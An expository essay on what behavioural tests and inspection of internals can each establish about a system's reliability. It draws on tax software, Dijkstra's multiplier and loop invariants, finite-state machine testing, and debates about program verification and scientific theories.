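# Testing behaviour and inspecting internals: what each can establish about a complex system's reliability

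## What it means to test a system built for many cases

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. Engineers test circuits in much the same way, and so do the companies that train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. All of them build systems that must handle far more cases than they can test. A program that computes income tax, for example, has to work for every household that may use it, each with its own mix of wages, children and savings, but its makers can try only a small share of those households before the filing season opens. Their beliefs about the others are based on that sample or on someone's inspection of how the program works inside. Computer scientists have argued since the 1960s over how much each kind of evidence can establish, and the argument now extends to language models.

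This section uses tax software as its example because most people know roughly what it is for and researchers have analysed several tax programs in detail.

### A tax program, its specification and its inputs

A specification states what the system should do in each case it was built for. For a tax program, the specification is ultimately the law. HMRC, the British tax authority, turns part of the law into documents for software developers, including one in its *Self Assessment technical specifications (2026) for individual returns* on how to calculate the tax. American developers get less help. The IRS keeps no tax program of its own, as Bock, Molisee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TaxCalcBench*. The rules exist only as English text, more than 75,000 pages of it for the federal and state tax codes together, and someone has to turn each sentence into code. Line 1a of the American form,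 for example, is for total wages, but the instructions list two kinds of pay that the code must subtract from the sum of the wage slips.

"Right" here means right by the specification, which may itself contain mistakes. McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, distinguishes doubt about the requirements from doubt about whether the software meets them. A developer who checks code against a faulty specification will reproduce the fault. McDermid thinks testing always has a role in reducing doubt about the requirements, because only testing checks the engineers' understanding of the outside world.

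The input space is the set of all cases the system may meet. *Metamorphic Testing and Debugging of Tax Preparation Software* (Tizpaz-Niari, Darian and colleagues, 2022) defines it as a product. If a tax form has $n$ fields, and $D_i$ is the set of values that field $i$ can take, then the input space is $D = D_1 \times D_2 \times \dots \times D_n$, and the program is a function $F$ that assigns an amount of money to each member of $D$. This space grows quickly as fields are added. A toy form with five filing statuses and two amounts, each a whole number of dollars below 100,000, allows 50 billion different returns. A machine that checked a thousand returns a second would need about nineteen months to check them all, and a third such amount would raise that to about 158,000 years. Testing every case in the input space is called exhaustive testing, and it is impossible in practice for a real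 tax form.

In a behavioural test, or black-box test, people run the system on some of its possible inputs and judge only the outputs. The alternative is to inspect the system's internals, the code or circuitry that produces those outputs, which is also called white-box checking.

In *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code*, Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko (2020) first tested a system's behaviour and then inspected its internals. The French state computes income tax with about 92,000 lines of rules written in its own programming language, which dates from 1990. The three wanted to work out exactly what programs in that language do. At first they had only the tax authority's public online simulator, so they made up test cases, typed them in by hand and adjusted their account of the language until its results matched the simulator's. Later the authority let them into its offices to read the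 source code of the program that translates the rules. Reading it resolved their remaining questions, including how some custom operators behave. The work took over a year.

An oddity in the language illustrates the difference between the two methods. To round a positive amount, most programs add 0.5 and drop the fraction, but the French one adds 0.50005. The two rules disagree only when the fractional part lies between 0.49995 and 0.5. If fractions were evenly distributed, a tester would find a disagreement about once in 20,000 tries, while someone reading the line of code would see the difference immediately.

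### Right in every case, or wrong no more often than a stated rate

People who call a program reliable may mean that it is right in every case, or that it goes wrong no more often than some stated rate, say once in ten thousand returns. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these two claims. If $S(x)$ is the set of answers that the specification allows on input $x$, the first claim is that $F(x)$ belongs to $S(x)$ for every $x$ in $D$.

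The claim about a rate needs something that the claim about every case can do without, namely an account of which inputs will turn up and how often. Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, call this the operational profile: the probability with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. The failure probability is the chance that the system violates its specification on an input drawn from that profile. In symbols, with $p(x)$ for the probability of input $x$,

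$$\theta = \sum_{x \,:\, F(x) \notin S(x)} p(x),$$

that is, the total probability of all the inputs on which the program is wrong. Musa and Ackerman also distinguish a failure, which is a run with the wrong output, from a fault, which is the defect in the instructions that lies behind it. A single fault may cause a million failures or none, depending on who uses the program.

Britain changed its capital gains tax rates partway through the 2024/25 tax year. *HMRC alert* (Sledge, 2026) reported a warning from the accountancy firm BDO that HMRC's online software could not automatically calculate the correct tax for people affected by the change. If, to use invented figures, one taxpayer in 500 is affected and the software is right about everyone else, its failure probability over the whole population is 0.002. For an accountant with a quarter of clients affected because they sold shares that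 year, the same software has a failure probability of 0.25. The claim that it is right in every case is false for both the whole population and the accountant's clients. HMRC had met such cases before. ICAEW's *Exclusions from 2021/22 self assessment online filing* (2022) summarises an official list of returns that people had to file on paper because the software might compute too much or too little tax. HMRC kept the software in service for everyone else.

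The claim about every case is the stronger of the two. If it holds, $\theta$ is zero whatever the profile. The reverse does not follow, since a program can have a failure probability of zero and still contain a fault that only impossible or unheard-of inputs would trigger. For many purposes such a fault is harmless. But a low failure rate is an average, and it may not help a person whose case falls in a class where the program fails. American taxpayers, for example, are responsible for errors in their returns even when software bugs cause them, as Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues note.

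### What one test settles

One failed test is enough to refute the claim that a program is right in every case. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues tested OpenTaxSolver, a free American tax program, on rules including those for the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for people on low and moderate incomes. In 2020 a married couple filing jointly could claim the credit only if their income was 56,844 dollars or less. The researchers' tool generated more than 18,000 random test cases for this rule within fifteen minutes, and the 2020 version of the program failed all of them because it did not properly check the income limit. The failures after the first added nothing to the refutation, but they helped to show how wide the fault was.

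By contrast, a passed test shows only that the program handled the tried case correctly. The same program also mishandled a rule that denied the credit to married people who filed separately. It failed most of the tests of this rule but passed a few, and the researchers found that the passes all involved incomes below 16,720 dollars and a computed return below 80. A tester whose examples all fell within those limits would have seen nothing wrong. A pass is not much evidence even about cases that look similar. Musa and Ackerman remark that an input that works and one that fails may differ by only one bit among thousands.

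The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists the main exceptions to the claim in its title. If there are only a few possible inputs, one can test them all. One can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that if the program is correct for one input in a class it is correct for all of them, and then test one input from each class.

The American tax table shows why such a proof needs knowledge of how the program works. For taxable incomes under 100,000 dollars, the IRS requires people to look up their tax in a table whose rows are mostly 50 dollars wide. A single parent who files as head of household owes 2,792 dollars on any income from 26,000 up to 26,050. If a tax program looks up the row, one test covers the whole row. If it instead applies the percentage rates to the exact income, it gives the correct 2,792 on 26,025 dollars but an incorrect 2,789 on 26,000.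 A correct result on 26,025 does not reveal which method the program uses, so that test alone cannot justify a conclusion about the rest of the row.

These points do not apply in the same way to a claim about a rate. A single failure does not refute the claim that a program errs once in ten thousand returns, and a long run of passes supports it to a degree that statisticians can calculate as a confidence bound.

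### Who says what the right answer is

The discussion so far has assumed that the tester can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A procedure for doing this is called a test oracle, and the difficulty of getting one is the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term "test oracle" to William Howden in 1978. A machine can generate thousands of made-up tax returns, but working out the tax due on each requires either a tax expert with enough time or a second program already known to be right, which would largely remove the need for the first.

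In practice, testers rely on imperfect sources for the correct answers. Bock and colleagues, who work at the tax software firm Column Tax, took their answers from human experts and checked them with a conventional tax program. Agreement between the two is reassuring unless both rest on the same misreading of the law. Merigoux and colleagues took their expected answers from the state's simulator, which suited their aim of reproducing what the state's program does but could not show whether that program follows the law.

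Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues had no correct answers to check the software against, so they compared taxpayers with each other. If two people are alike in everything but age, the older one should get back at least as much as the younger, whatever the right figures are. The tester can run both returns and check only which refund is larger. Computer scientists call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Testing this way needs no expert for each case, and it found the faults in OpenTaxSolver. But a faulty program can easily satisfy the rule by accident. One that refunded 100 dollars to everybody would pass the age test every time.

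Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. The age rule is complete but unsound. A tester can take a failed test as a refutation only if the oracle is complete. Otherwise the program may have been right and the oracle wrong, as would happen if a tester working from percentages marked the correct 2,792 dollars as an error. A passed test settles even its own case only if the oracle is sound, and soundness is usually harder to get than completeness.

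### Learned systems

A person wrote every rule in the tax programs described so far. A learned system instead gets its behaviour from training on data. The learned systems that matter here are neural networks, including language models. A neural network turns its input into numbers and applies a long series of simple operations, such as multiplication and addition, to produce an output. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights. Training adjusts the weights step by step to improve the outputs on the training data, after which they stay fixed. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, which change with the input. Anyone with the network's file can read every weight and record every activation exactly. But no weight has a label such as "line 1a", and no programmer chose its value for a reason that could be looked up.

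One can still run behavioural tests on such a system. In mid-2025, Bock and colleagues gave 51 invented tax returns to four language models. The scores are out of date, but they still show how much a result depends on the marking. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the four, got 32% of returns right on every line that counted. The figure was 52% when the researchers allowed an error of five dollars per line, and 81% when they counted single lines instead of whole returns. A failure rate therefore means little without a definition of failure. Bock and colleagues hold that only the strict count matters, because the IRS expects an exact return. They also ran each model on each return four times and found the results inconsistent. A pass shows that a conventional program handles at least the case tried, but if a system's output varies by chance, a pass covers only one run of that case, unless one counts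 the random choices as part of the input.

The oracle problem arises again when one language model marks another's answers. *Thomson* (2026) describes TaxEval, a test with 1,223 hard tax questions that call for worked answers in prose. Experts wrote the questions, but a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, marks both the final figure and the reasoning, so anyone who relies on the marks is relying on a second learned system.

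Researchers disagreed early about what this evidence is worth. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and held that only a mechanism's structure can establish that it works in every case. Musa and Ackerman did not require certainty, and held that a sample of runs can support a stated failure rate. People disagree about whether either kind of evidence is enough for learned systems, whose structure nobody designed and whose uses are hard to list in advance.

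## The argument that only structure can vouch for every case

Dijkstra used a multiplier as his main example in arguing against relying on tests. In "On the reliability of mechanisms", a section of *Notes on Structured Programming*, he described a computer that his university had installed some years before. According to its documentation, it contained a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers (numbers of 27 binary digits). He wondered how anyone could tell whether the circuit did this correctly.

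Dijkstra estimated that testing every multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. Two factors have 54 binary digits between them, so there are $2^{54}$ pairs, about 18 million billion. One multiplication took the machine some tens of microseconds. At 20 microseconds each, the full set would take about 11,400 years. Dijkstra concluded that exhaustive testing was out of the question even for a single component of a computer.

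If the multiplier ran without a pause for a working life of ten years, it would get through fewer than one in a thousand of the pairs it is supposed to handle. Dijkstra still required it to be right for every pair, even though most errors would never come up, because nobody knows in advance which few pairs it will be given. A programmer who writes "the product of x and y" does not know the values and does not want to know them, which is safe only if the circuit is right for whatever pair turns up.

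A tester who treats the multiplier as a black box can try only a negligible fraction of the possible multiplications. These tests may miss entire classes of critical cases, such as those in which a carry has to travel through every digit. Dijkstra therefore held that "our only hope lies in not regarding the mechanism as a black box". He called the alternative "taking the structure of the mechanism into account", and he applied it to programs as well as circuits.

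In *Structured programming* (EWD268), a working document of August 1969, Dijkstra argued that a program has too many possible inputs for sampling to demonstrate its correctness. He added that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. This resembles Popper's view that experiments can refute a scientific theory but not prove it. Dijkstra concluded that a proof of correctness should depend only on the program's text. This is stronger than his conclusion in the *Notes*, because someone can take a mechanism's structure into account and still run tests, but a proof that depends only on the text does not rely on them.

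### How a proof covers the untried cases

A short program for multiplying by repeated addition shows what Dijkstra had in mind. It takes two whole numbers $a$ and $b$, neither of them negative, and leaves its answer in $z$:

```
z := 0;  x := a;  y := b
while y > 0:
    z := z + x
    y := y - 1
```

For $a = 3$ and $b = 4$, the value of $z$ goes through 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 while $y$ counts down from 4 to 0. Both numbers keep changing, but $z + x \cdot y$ is 12 at every stage. An equation that stays true each time round a loop is called an invariant, and here the invariant is

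$$z + x \cdot y = a \cdot b.$$

It holds before the loop starts, because $z$ is 0, $x$ is $a$ and $y$ is $b$. One turn of the loop replaces $z$ by $z + x$ and $y$ by $y - 1$, and

$$(z + x) + x \cdot (y - 1) = z + x \cdot y,$$

so if the invariant was true before the turn, it is true after it. By mathematical induction it is then true after any number of turns. Finally, $y$ starts at $b$ and drops by one each time, so it reaches 0 after exactly $b$ turns and the loop stops. At that point the invariant reads $z = a \cdot b$, which is the specification.

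The proof uses no particular numbers and covers infinitely many pairs. Suppose a saboteur adds a line that increases $z$ by 1 whenever $x$ is 7,654,321 and $y$ is 1,234,567. A tester who tried a million random pairs of 27-bit numbers would have less than a 1% chance of noticing. Anyone repeating the proof would get stuck at once, because the two sides of the second equation would no longer always be equal. Writing out the proof also shows where it stops applying. It applies only if $y$ reaches 0 from above, which excludes negative values of $b$. For those values the loop never runs, so the program gives 0 for $3 \times (-2)$.

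Dijkstra set his readers a similar exercise on powers, in which $z \cdot x^y$ stays constant. After a long proof about a simple search loop, he admitted that its pomp and length infuriated him too. He wanted programmers to rely on theorems about a few familiar structures and avoid clever constructions, rather than write such a proof for every loop.

The restriction to simple structures was meant for large programs. If a program has $N$ components, each correct with probability $p$, the whole program is correct with probability roughly $p^N$. A program with a thousand components, each 99.9% likely to be correct, has about a 37% chance of being correct. Each component therefore has to be almost certain to be correct, and the work of showing that the components fit together must not increase too fast as the program grows.

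In *Structured programming*, Dijkstra counted that work for a program made of $N$ two-way choices in a row. Following every route through it means checking $2^N$ routes, with $N$ steps on each. The alternative is to show that both branches of a choice achieve one stated effect, which takes two steps, and then use only that effect in the rest of the reasoning. This takes $3N$ steps in total. For twenty choices, the first method takes about 21 million steps and the second takes 60. The blogger egdaylight calls this second method a grey-box model, because the reader looks inside the program, but only at part of it at a time. Dijkstra believed the approach would work for really large programs but conceded he had tried it only on small ones.

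### When a finite test is enough

Some programs have few enough possible inputs that every one can be tested. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, reported on an automated test of a control algorithm already in service, which ran 320 cases a second on each core of an ordinary computer. He estimated that a 32-core machine could take less than 24 hours to test every input to a program that takes three 8-bit integers and three yes/no flags. Those inputs total 27 bits, which gives about 134 million cases, and testing them at his rate would take less than four hours. Adding one 8-bit input would raise the time to 39 days, and adding two would raise it to 27 years.

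Most of the running time went on the oracle. Without it, Ashmore could run about a million cases a second on each core. At that speed, 32 cores would test all $2^{54}$ of Dijkstra's multiplications in about eighteen years, so testing the 1960s multiplier exhaustively is no longer so impractical. But a 64-bit multiplier has $2^{128}$ possible input pairs, which would take the same machine more than $10^{23}$ years to test.

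Ashmore also proposed testing every input in only the part of the input space that matters most. If a monitoring program has to put a plant into a safe state under a few million combinations of readings, engineers can test all of them. They still need other evidence about false alarms.

An exhaustive test of this kind assumes that the output depends only on the current input. A program that stores something between runs may handle every input correctly during the test and still get one wrong later. For such a system, a case is a whole sequence of inputs, which can be any length. The standard model is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a finite number of states. Its current state and the next input determine its output and its next state.

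Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, explain why no finite set of tests is enough without further knowledge of the machine. If the longest test has $N$ inputs, a faulty machine may behave correctly for $N$ inputs and go wrong on the next. A known limit on the number of states removes this problem. They trace this idea to Moore (1956) and Hennie (1964).

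A turnstile, which is also one of their examples, shows how the limit helps. A coin unlocks it, and further coins change nothing. A push then lets one person through and locks it again. Suppose that the tester can reset the device and knows that it has at most two states. Three tests are then enough:

- push, push
- coin, push, push
- coin, coin, push

The bar does not yield to a push after a reset, but it does after a coin. The device must therefore be in a different state each time, and since it has only two states, the tester has reached both. If a second push on the locked turnstile also fails, the first push must have left it locked. The tester can work out the effect of every other move in the same way, and then predict the response to any sequence of moves, however long.

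The conclusion fails without the limit. A faulty turnstile with only three states can pass all three tests and still lock itself again on the third coin in a row.

Vasilevskii and Chow independently found a general recipe, the W-method. Larrauri and Bloem (2022), in *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions*, describe how it works. The tester begins with input sequences that reach every state of the specification. Each is followed by every possible sequence of $e + 1$ inputs, where $e$ is the number of extra states that the device may have beyond those in the specification. The tester then adds inputs that tell the states apart. If the specification has $|S|$ states and accepts $|I|$ different inputs, the number of tests is of the order of

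$$|S|^2 \cdot |I|^{\,e+1}.$$

The method needs few tests if $e$ is small. The turnstile takes $3 \cdot 2^e$ tests, or three if there are no extra states. But every yes/no variable in a device's memory can double the number of states, as Vaandrager and Melse point out. A turnstile needs one such variable. Adding four more would allow 32 states, which makes $e$ 30 and requires about 3.2 billion tests. According to Larrauri and Bloem, the sequences that cause this growth are unavoidable. Moore's example of a combination lock shows why. A device that misbehaves only after one particular sequence of inputs may give no sign of it until somebody enters that sequence.

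For this reason Vaandrager and Melse consider a small limit on the number of states unrealistic for a black box. They assume instead that every state lies within $k$ inputs of a state the tester already knows how to reach. This allows many more states, and $k = 1$ is enough to include the turnstile that locks on the third coin. The assumption still concerns the device's internals. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method to a wider class of machines, and its guarantee also holds only for devices that satisfy such an assumption.

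The tester cannot get such a limit on the number of states from the outputs, because a device with a million states can imitate one with two for as long as the tests last. Someone has to inspect the device, but the inspection may be brief. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare notes that a machine with $K$ bits for its state has at most $2^K$ states, so counting the bits is enough to give a limit. These results support the *Notes*, where Dijkstra asks only that people take structure into account. They count against the claim in EWD268 that a proof should depend on the program's text alone, because a test combined with one fact about the structure can also cover every case.

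### Whether people can prove real programs correct

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, doubted that proofs could do for software what Dijkstra hoped. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem as colleagues read its proof, rephrase it, use the result and connect it with others, and not just because someone has written a proof down. Even this process can miss an error for years. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture was accepted for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw. Formal proofs about programs, they said, don't go through this process at all, because they are long and shallow and nobody wants to read them.

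This objection does not apply to the proof about repeated addition, which anyone can read in a minute. De Millo and colleagues did not object to proofs about algorithms of that size, but they denied that small proofs could be combined into a proof of a billing system or an operating system. Real systems are full of patches and special cases, and they cited an estimate that user interfaces and error messages make up more than half of the code. Changing a single line may also mean starting the proof again.

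Dijkstra's count of $3N$ steps assumes that a large program can consist of parts whose effects are short to state, which De Millo and colleagues denied. Dijkstra wrote in *Structured programming* that if the labour of verifying how the parts fit together still grew exponentially with their number, "we had better admit defeat". He also limited his claim to well-structured programs, believing there were enough of them for every practical task. In a note on *Letter to the Editor*, his 1979 reply to De Millo and colleagues, Leslie Lamport complained that they had compared a reasonable engineering approach with a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held, but added that there were unfortunately quite a few of those.

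De Millo and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet verified a working system, and predicted that an automatic verifier would never pass a real-life program. That prediction has failed. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, gives the example of seL4, an operating system kernel (the core program that controls the rest of the machine) whose functions are all verified. He also mentions CompCert, a C compiler in which researchers found bugs in the unverified parts. He thinks the evidence suggests that verified code does not have bugs.

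Paulson works in verification, and two successes do not show that most software could be verified in the same way. But they weaken the argument from unread proofs. A computer can check every step of a formal proof, so people need only understand the theorem and trust the checker, which may be far shorter than the proofs it checks. Trust in an automatic verifier need not be blind if independent experts can examine the checker, although De Millo and colleagues thought it would have to be.

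### Proofs and physical machines

James Fetzer's 1988 objection would hold even if every proof were short and everyone read it. In *Program verification* he argued that algorithms are logical structures that people can prove things about, whereas programs are causal models of those structures. A running program's behaviour depends on a physical machine, and no deduction can guarantee what that machine will do. He concluded that program verification could not, even in theory, be a completely reliable way to guarantee performance.

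Dijkstra had dealt with a similar complaint in the *Notes*. He wrote that nobody should be amazed when a program proved correct for a perfect world goes wrong on an imperfect machine. His remedy was to list the properties that the machine's operations must have for the proof to hold. One of his example programs computes the remainder when $a$ is divided by another number, and its proof needs exact whole-number arithmetic only between 0 and $2a$.

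He had learnt the value of such lists from a mistake. When he and his colleagues implemented the programming language ALGOL 60, they let the machine treat two numbers as equal if they differed only in the last digit stored. Programmers could no longer conclude from $a = b$ and $b = c$ that $a = c$, and the comparison proved almost useless. The team quickly reversed the decision. Rounding also matters for proofs about neural networks, which compute with numbers of limited precision.

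The proof about repeated addition likewise depends on the machine adding exactly up to $a \cdot b$. If the machine keeps only 27 bits of each result, the program fails on $20{,}000 \times 20{,}000$, because 400 million is too large to store. The algebra is still correct, but the machine doesn't meet one of its conditions. The proof reduces the question of whether every product is correct to whether the adder is exact.

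An adder for two 27-bit numbers also has $2^{54}$ possible inputs, so nobody could have tested all of them on Dijkstra's machine either. But one common design adds digit by digit, with a small circuit for each binary digit. Each circuit receives two digits and a carry, so it has eight possible inputs. An engineer can try all eight on each of the 27 circuits, in 216 tests, and then prove by induction that a chain of correct circuits adds correctly. Together, the tests and the proof about the structure cover all 18 million billion cases.

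Fetzer's point still applies to what the induction leaves out. Neighbouring circuits might disturb each other, or one might wear out. Tests cannot rule this out for good, since a circuit that passes all of them may fail the next day. Paulson answers that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He points out that physicists also prove theorems about simplified models and then check their predictions against the world. Fetzer is right that a proof cannot guarantee a machine's behaviour, but a sample of runs cannot guarantee it either, so his point is no reason to prefer the sample.

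### Errors in the specification

Ashmore notes that an exhaustive test cannot reveal a mistake in the specification, and neither can a proof. De Millo and colleagues explained that people's requirements start out informal, so the step from them to a formal specification must also be informal, and no formal proof can cover it. They added that a proof is worth something only if the specification and the program are developed independently. In practice, developers often change one to fit the other after a failure, and agreement between the two then means less.

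How serious this is depends on the specification. It is hard to misunderstand $z = a \cdot b$, but much easier to misunderstand the payroll rules of the French national railway, which according to De Millo and colleagues had over 3,000 pay rates, including one for going uphill and one for going downhill. If the specification misstates one of these rules, a program proved to meet it will still pay the wrong amount to everyone the rule covers.

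This is one reason why people still test seL4. When Paulson asked Gerwin Klein about it, Klein listed tests of verified code that check whether the kernel's interface is what people intended, as well as tests of speed, of configurations the proof does not cover, and of code the proof assumes to be correct. Someone who had read and accepted the whole proof would still learn something from a failure in any of these tests.

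## What programs and scientific theories have in common when they are tested

Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line, and physicists can derive from it the path of any planet, moon or comet. The program that multiplies by repeated addition is hardly longer, and it gives an answer for every pair of non-negative whole numbers. Both cover an unlimited range of cases, and people usually check them on only a few. This is why Dijkstra's remark about tests and bugs resembles philosophy of science.

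The philosopher Karl Popper stressed an asymmetry in such checks. One counterexample refutes a general claim, but confirming cases do not prove it unless they include every case. For example, a single metal that shrinks as it gets hotter would refute the claim that every metal expands when heated, but a thousand metals that expand would not prove it, because the next one may shrink.

Popper went further and held that nobody can prove a theory true or even probable, as Aaron Sloman (1978) mentions in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*. This stronger view is harder to apply to programs, because a tester who knows a program's operational profile can draw a random sample of the inputs expected in use. Nobody can draw a fair sample of all the places and times that a law of physics covers.

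Philosophers disagree about whether a program can be a theory. *Are Computer Programs Scientific Theories?* (Rapaport, 2010) collects arguments on both sides. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, Philip Johnson-Laird and Zenon Pylyshyn all held that people can express theories as programs. Rapaport thinks this is useful because the author has to fill in every detail and anyone can then run the program to see what it predicts. James Moor and Paul Thagard disagreed. They argued that a program is neither a set of declarative sentences nor a set of mathematical structures that satisfy some axioms, which are two common views of what a theory is. A program isn't a set of declarative sentences because an instruction such as "Add x to z" cannot be true or false.

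The objection is weaker for some programming languages. Eden (2007), in *Three Paradigms of Computer Science*, gives a short Lisp program that computes $xy + 3$ and looks very much like the mathematical definition of that function. But testers don't need to settle the matter, because a failed test refutes the claim that the program gives a correct output for every input. That claim is a declarative sentence, whatever kind of thing the program is.

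A program that simulates the weather involves the claim that it follows certain equations and the claim that those equations describe the weather. If the forecast is wrong even though the starting data were good, at least one of the claims is false, but nobody can tell which from the forecast alone.

### Sloman's account of what a program explains

Sloman was interested in theories that explain how something is possible, rather than when it will happen. He defined such an explanation roughly as a theory or system of representation that generates the possibilities. For example, chemists can work out many possible compounds from the bonds that each kind of atom can form. A grammar similarly generates the sentences of a language, including those that nobody has spoken. In his view, a program explains how the behaviours it can generate are possible.

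He required that people be able to derive the whole range of possibilities validly from the theory. If the theory is a program, they can do this by running it or, as he preferred, by reasoning about what it can do. A critic can then object that the theory does not generate the range its author claims, or that it generates too much. He thought nearly all psychological theories of perception and similar abilities failed in the first way, because they produced the required range "only in the mind of a sympathetic audience", which supplied the missing assumptions. A computer does not supply them, so an author who writes the theory as a program soon finds out what is missing.

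According to Sloman, people can often settle whether a theory generates the claimed range by studying its structure and what follows from it, rather than by empirical investigation. If the theory is too complex to survey completely, they can only try some cases. He compared this to an empirical investigation because the results are always partial and people cannot work them out in advance by ordinary reasoning. Testing a complex program may therefore feel like an experiment, but he insisted that the connections it reveals are logical or mathematical.

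If a program makes no random choices, its output follows logically from its text and input, as a theorem follows from axioms, whereas logic alone does not determine how a metal behaves when heated. Testers run the program because deriving the output by hand would take too long.

Running the same test twice therefore adds very little. Sloman wrote that repeating an observation does not increase support for a theory about what is possible, and only checks that nobody made a mistake the first time. Likewise, testing a new kind of case can reveal something new about a program, but if the program always gives the same output for the same input, repeating an input can only reveal a broken machine or a careless tester.

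He also argued that nobody can refute a theory that is only about what is possible. A psychological theory may imply that a person could count backwards from ninety-nine to the tune of "Silent Night", and it is not refuted if nobody ever does. A claim about a program is often easier to refute, because the tester can supply the circumstances. One run can settle whether the program prints a receipt when given a certain order. But the claim that some unspecified input makes the program reveal a password is like the claim about "Silent Night". One such input would prove it, while a search that finds none refutes it only if the search covers every input. Every claim that a program contains a bug has this form, so testing can prove that a program has a bug but cannot prove that it has none unless the tests cover every input.

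### A formula that passes its first forty tests

A formula from number theory illustrates the difference between trying cases and studying structure. Suppose someone claims that

$$f(n) = n^2 + n + 41$$

is a prime number for every whole number $n$ from 0 upwards. (A prime is a number greater than 1 that can be divided evenly only by 1 and itself.) The first five values are 41, 43, 47, 53 and 61, which are all prime. A tester who continues in order will get a prime every time up to $n = 39$, which gives 1,601. After forty passes in a row, many people would believe the claim.

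However, anyone who looks at the formula can see that the claim is false. If $n$ is 41, all three terms are multiples of 41, so their sum is too:

$$41^2 + 41 + 41 = 41 \cdot 43 = 1{,}763.$$

The first failure comes one step earlier, at $n = 40$. Since $40^2 + 40$ is $40 \cdot 41$, adding another 41 gives $41^2$, or 1,681. The same algebra rules out every other constant $c$ greater than 1 without testing any of them, because $n^2 + n + c$ equals $c^2$ when $n = c - 1$.

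But the tests do establish that the first forty values are all prime, which is hard to see from the formula. The easiest way to prove this is to check all forty, which is an exhaustive test of that small range. A tester could also have chosen better cases. Of the hundred values from $n = 0$ to $n = 99$, 14 are not prime. Ten random picks from that range would include at least one of these failures about 78% of the time, whereas the first forty values in order include none.

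The example also supports what Sloman wrote about complex programs. The result of dividing 1,601 by one number after another could not have been different, even though the work may feel like an experiment. The uncertain step is concluding from forty cases that the rest are the same, which is as risky in mathematics as in physics.

### Whether knowledge of programs is mathematical or empirical

Eden divides computer scientists into three camps on this question. Tony Hoare, in the camp that treats programs as mathematics, wrote in 1986 that programs are mathematical expressions and that people can deduce every detail of a computer's behaviour by logic. Donald Knuth similarly argued that computer science deals with man-made laws, which people can prove, whereas they never know natural laws with certainty.

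According to Eden, many software engineers think of their subject as engineering and measure reliability by testing. To assess a program for a microwave oven, for instance, they might run it ten thousand times in real ovens and count the failures. Eden treats De Millo, Lipton and Perlis as the main representatives of this camp because they thought real systems were too complex for proofs. He sides with another camp, which regards computer science as a natural science and combines deduction with experiments. Newell and Simon compared computer science to astronomy and geology in 1976.

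Even Hoare admitted that computers were so complicated and poorly defined that experiment was sometimes the only way to find out what they would do. But he did not consider such experiments science, because nobody could generalise from their results. This complaint is fair for tests of a black box, but less fair if the tester knows something about the structure, as with the turnstile known to have at most two states.

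Eden argues that the behaviour of even some very short programs is impossible to work out by analysis. One of his examples repeatedly applies the rule

$$x_{n+1} = r \cdot x_n \cdot (1 - x_n).$$

For some values of $r$ above 3, the results are chaotic, which means a tiny change in the starting value eventually makes a large difference. If $r$ is 3.9, two starting values that differ by a millionth usually lead to quite different numbers within a few dozen steps. In practice, finding the hundredth number requires computing the ninety-nine before it.

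People who cannot foresee every output of a program may still be able to prove something about all of them. If $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x(1 - x)$ lies between 0 and 1/4. With $r = 3.9$, the next number, $3.9x(1 - x)$, therefore lies between 0 and 0.975. By induction, so does every later number, for any starting value between 0 and 1. If the specification requires only that the numbers stay between 0 and 1, this proof covers every case (assuming exact arithmetic), although nobody can say what the hundredth number will be without computing it. Eden accepts that people can deduce some properties of programs, so the disagreement is about how many of the properties they care about can be deduced in this way.

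Eden counts what people learn by running programs as empirical knowledge, while Sloman calls the results mathematical. The two views are compatible because Eden is describing how people come to know a fact, and Sloman is describing the kind of fact that a test reveals. Someone who uses a computer to check whether a long number is prime learns a mathematical fact, but does so by trusting a physical machine. Fetzer's objection to program verification is about that trust.

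As Sloman points out, a program's output follows from its text, so someone may later find a proof that covers all the untested cases. Physicists cannot prove a law of nature in this way, because they can only derive it from other laws, which they must also check by observation.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Scientists cannot read the rules that nature follows, so they observe what happens, guess at a mechanism and test the guess. Programmers can usually read a program's source code, so a tester who treats the program as a black box accepts a limitation that scientists cannot avoid. Sometimes, though, the tester has no access to the code. Merigoux and colleagues were in much the same position as scientists until the French tax authority let them read its source code.

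Having a program's text does not help if nobody can follow it, and Sloman noted in 1978 that complex programs often fail in ways their designers cannot understand. Eden also points to programs that rewrite their own instructions as they run, such as some computer viruses. The original text of such a program does not include everything the computer will execute.

Scientists and engineers also respond differently to a bad result. In 1919 Arthur Eddington tested Einstein's general theory of relativity by measuring how much the sun bends starlight. If the measurement had contradicted the theory, Eden writes, people would have questioned either the theory or the experiment. When a program fails a test, engineers change the program. Eden's example is the Ariane 5 rocket that disintegrated forty seconds after launch because of a mistake in converting a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one. An appropriate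 test might have led the engineers to correct the program in time.

People judge a theory by the world but a program by its specification, which other people wrote. If a program and its specification disagree, the engineers may decide that the specification was wrong and change it instead of the program, whereas an astronomer whose theory disagrees with a planet's orbit cannot change the orbit.

### Inferring how a system works from what it does

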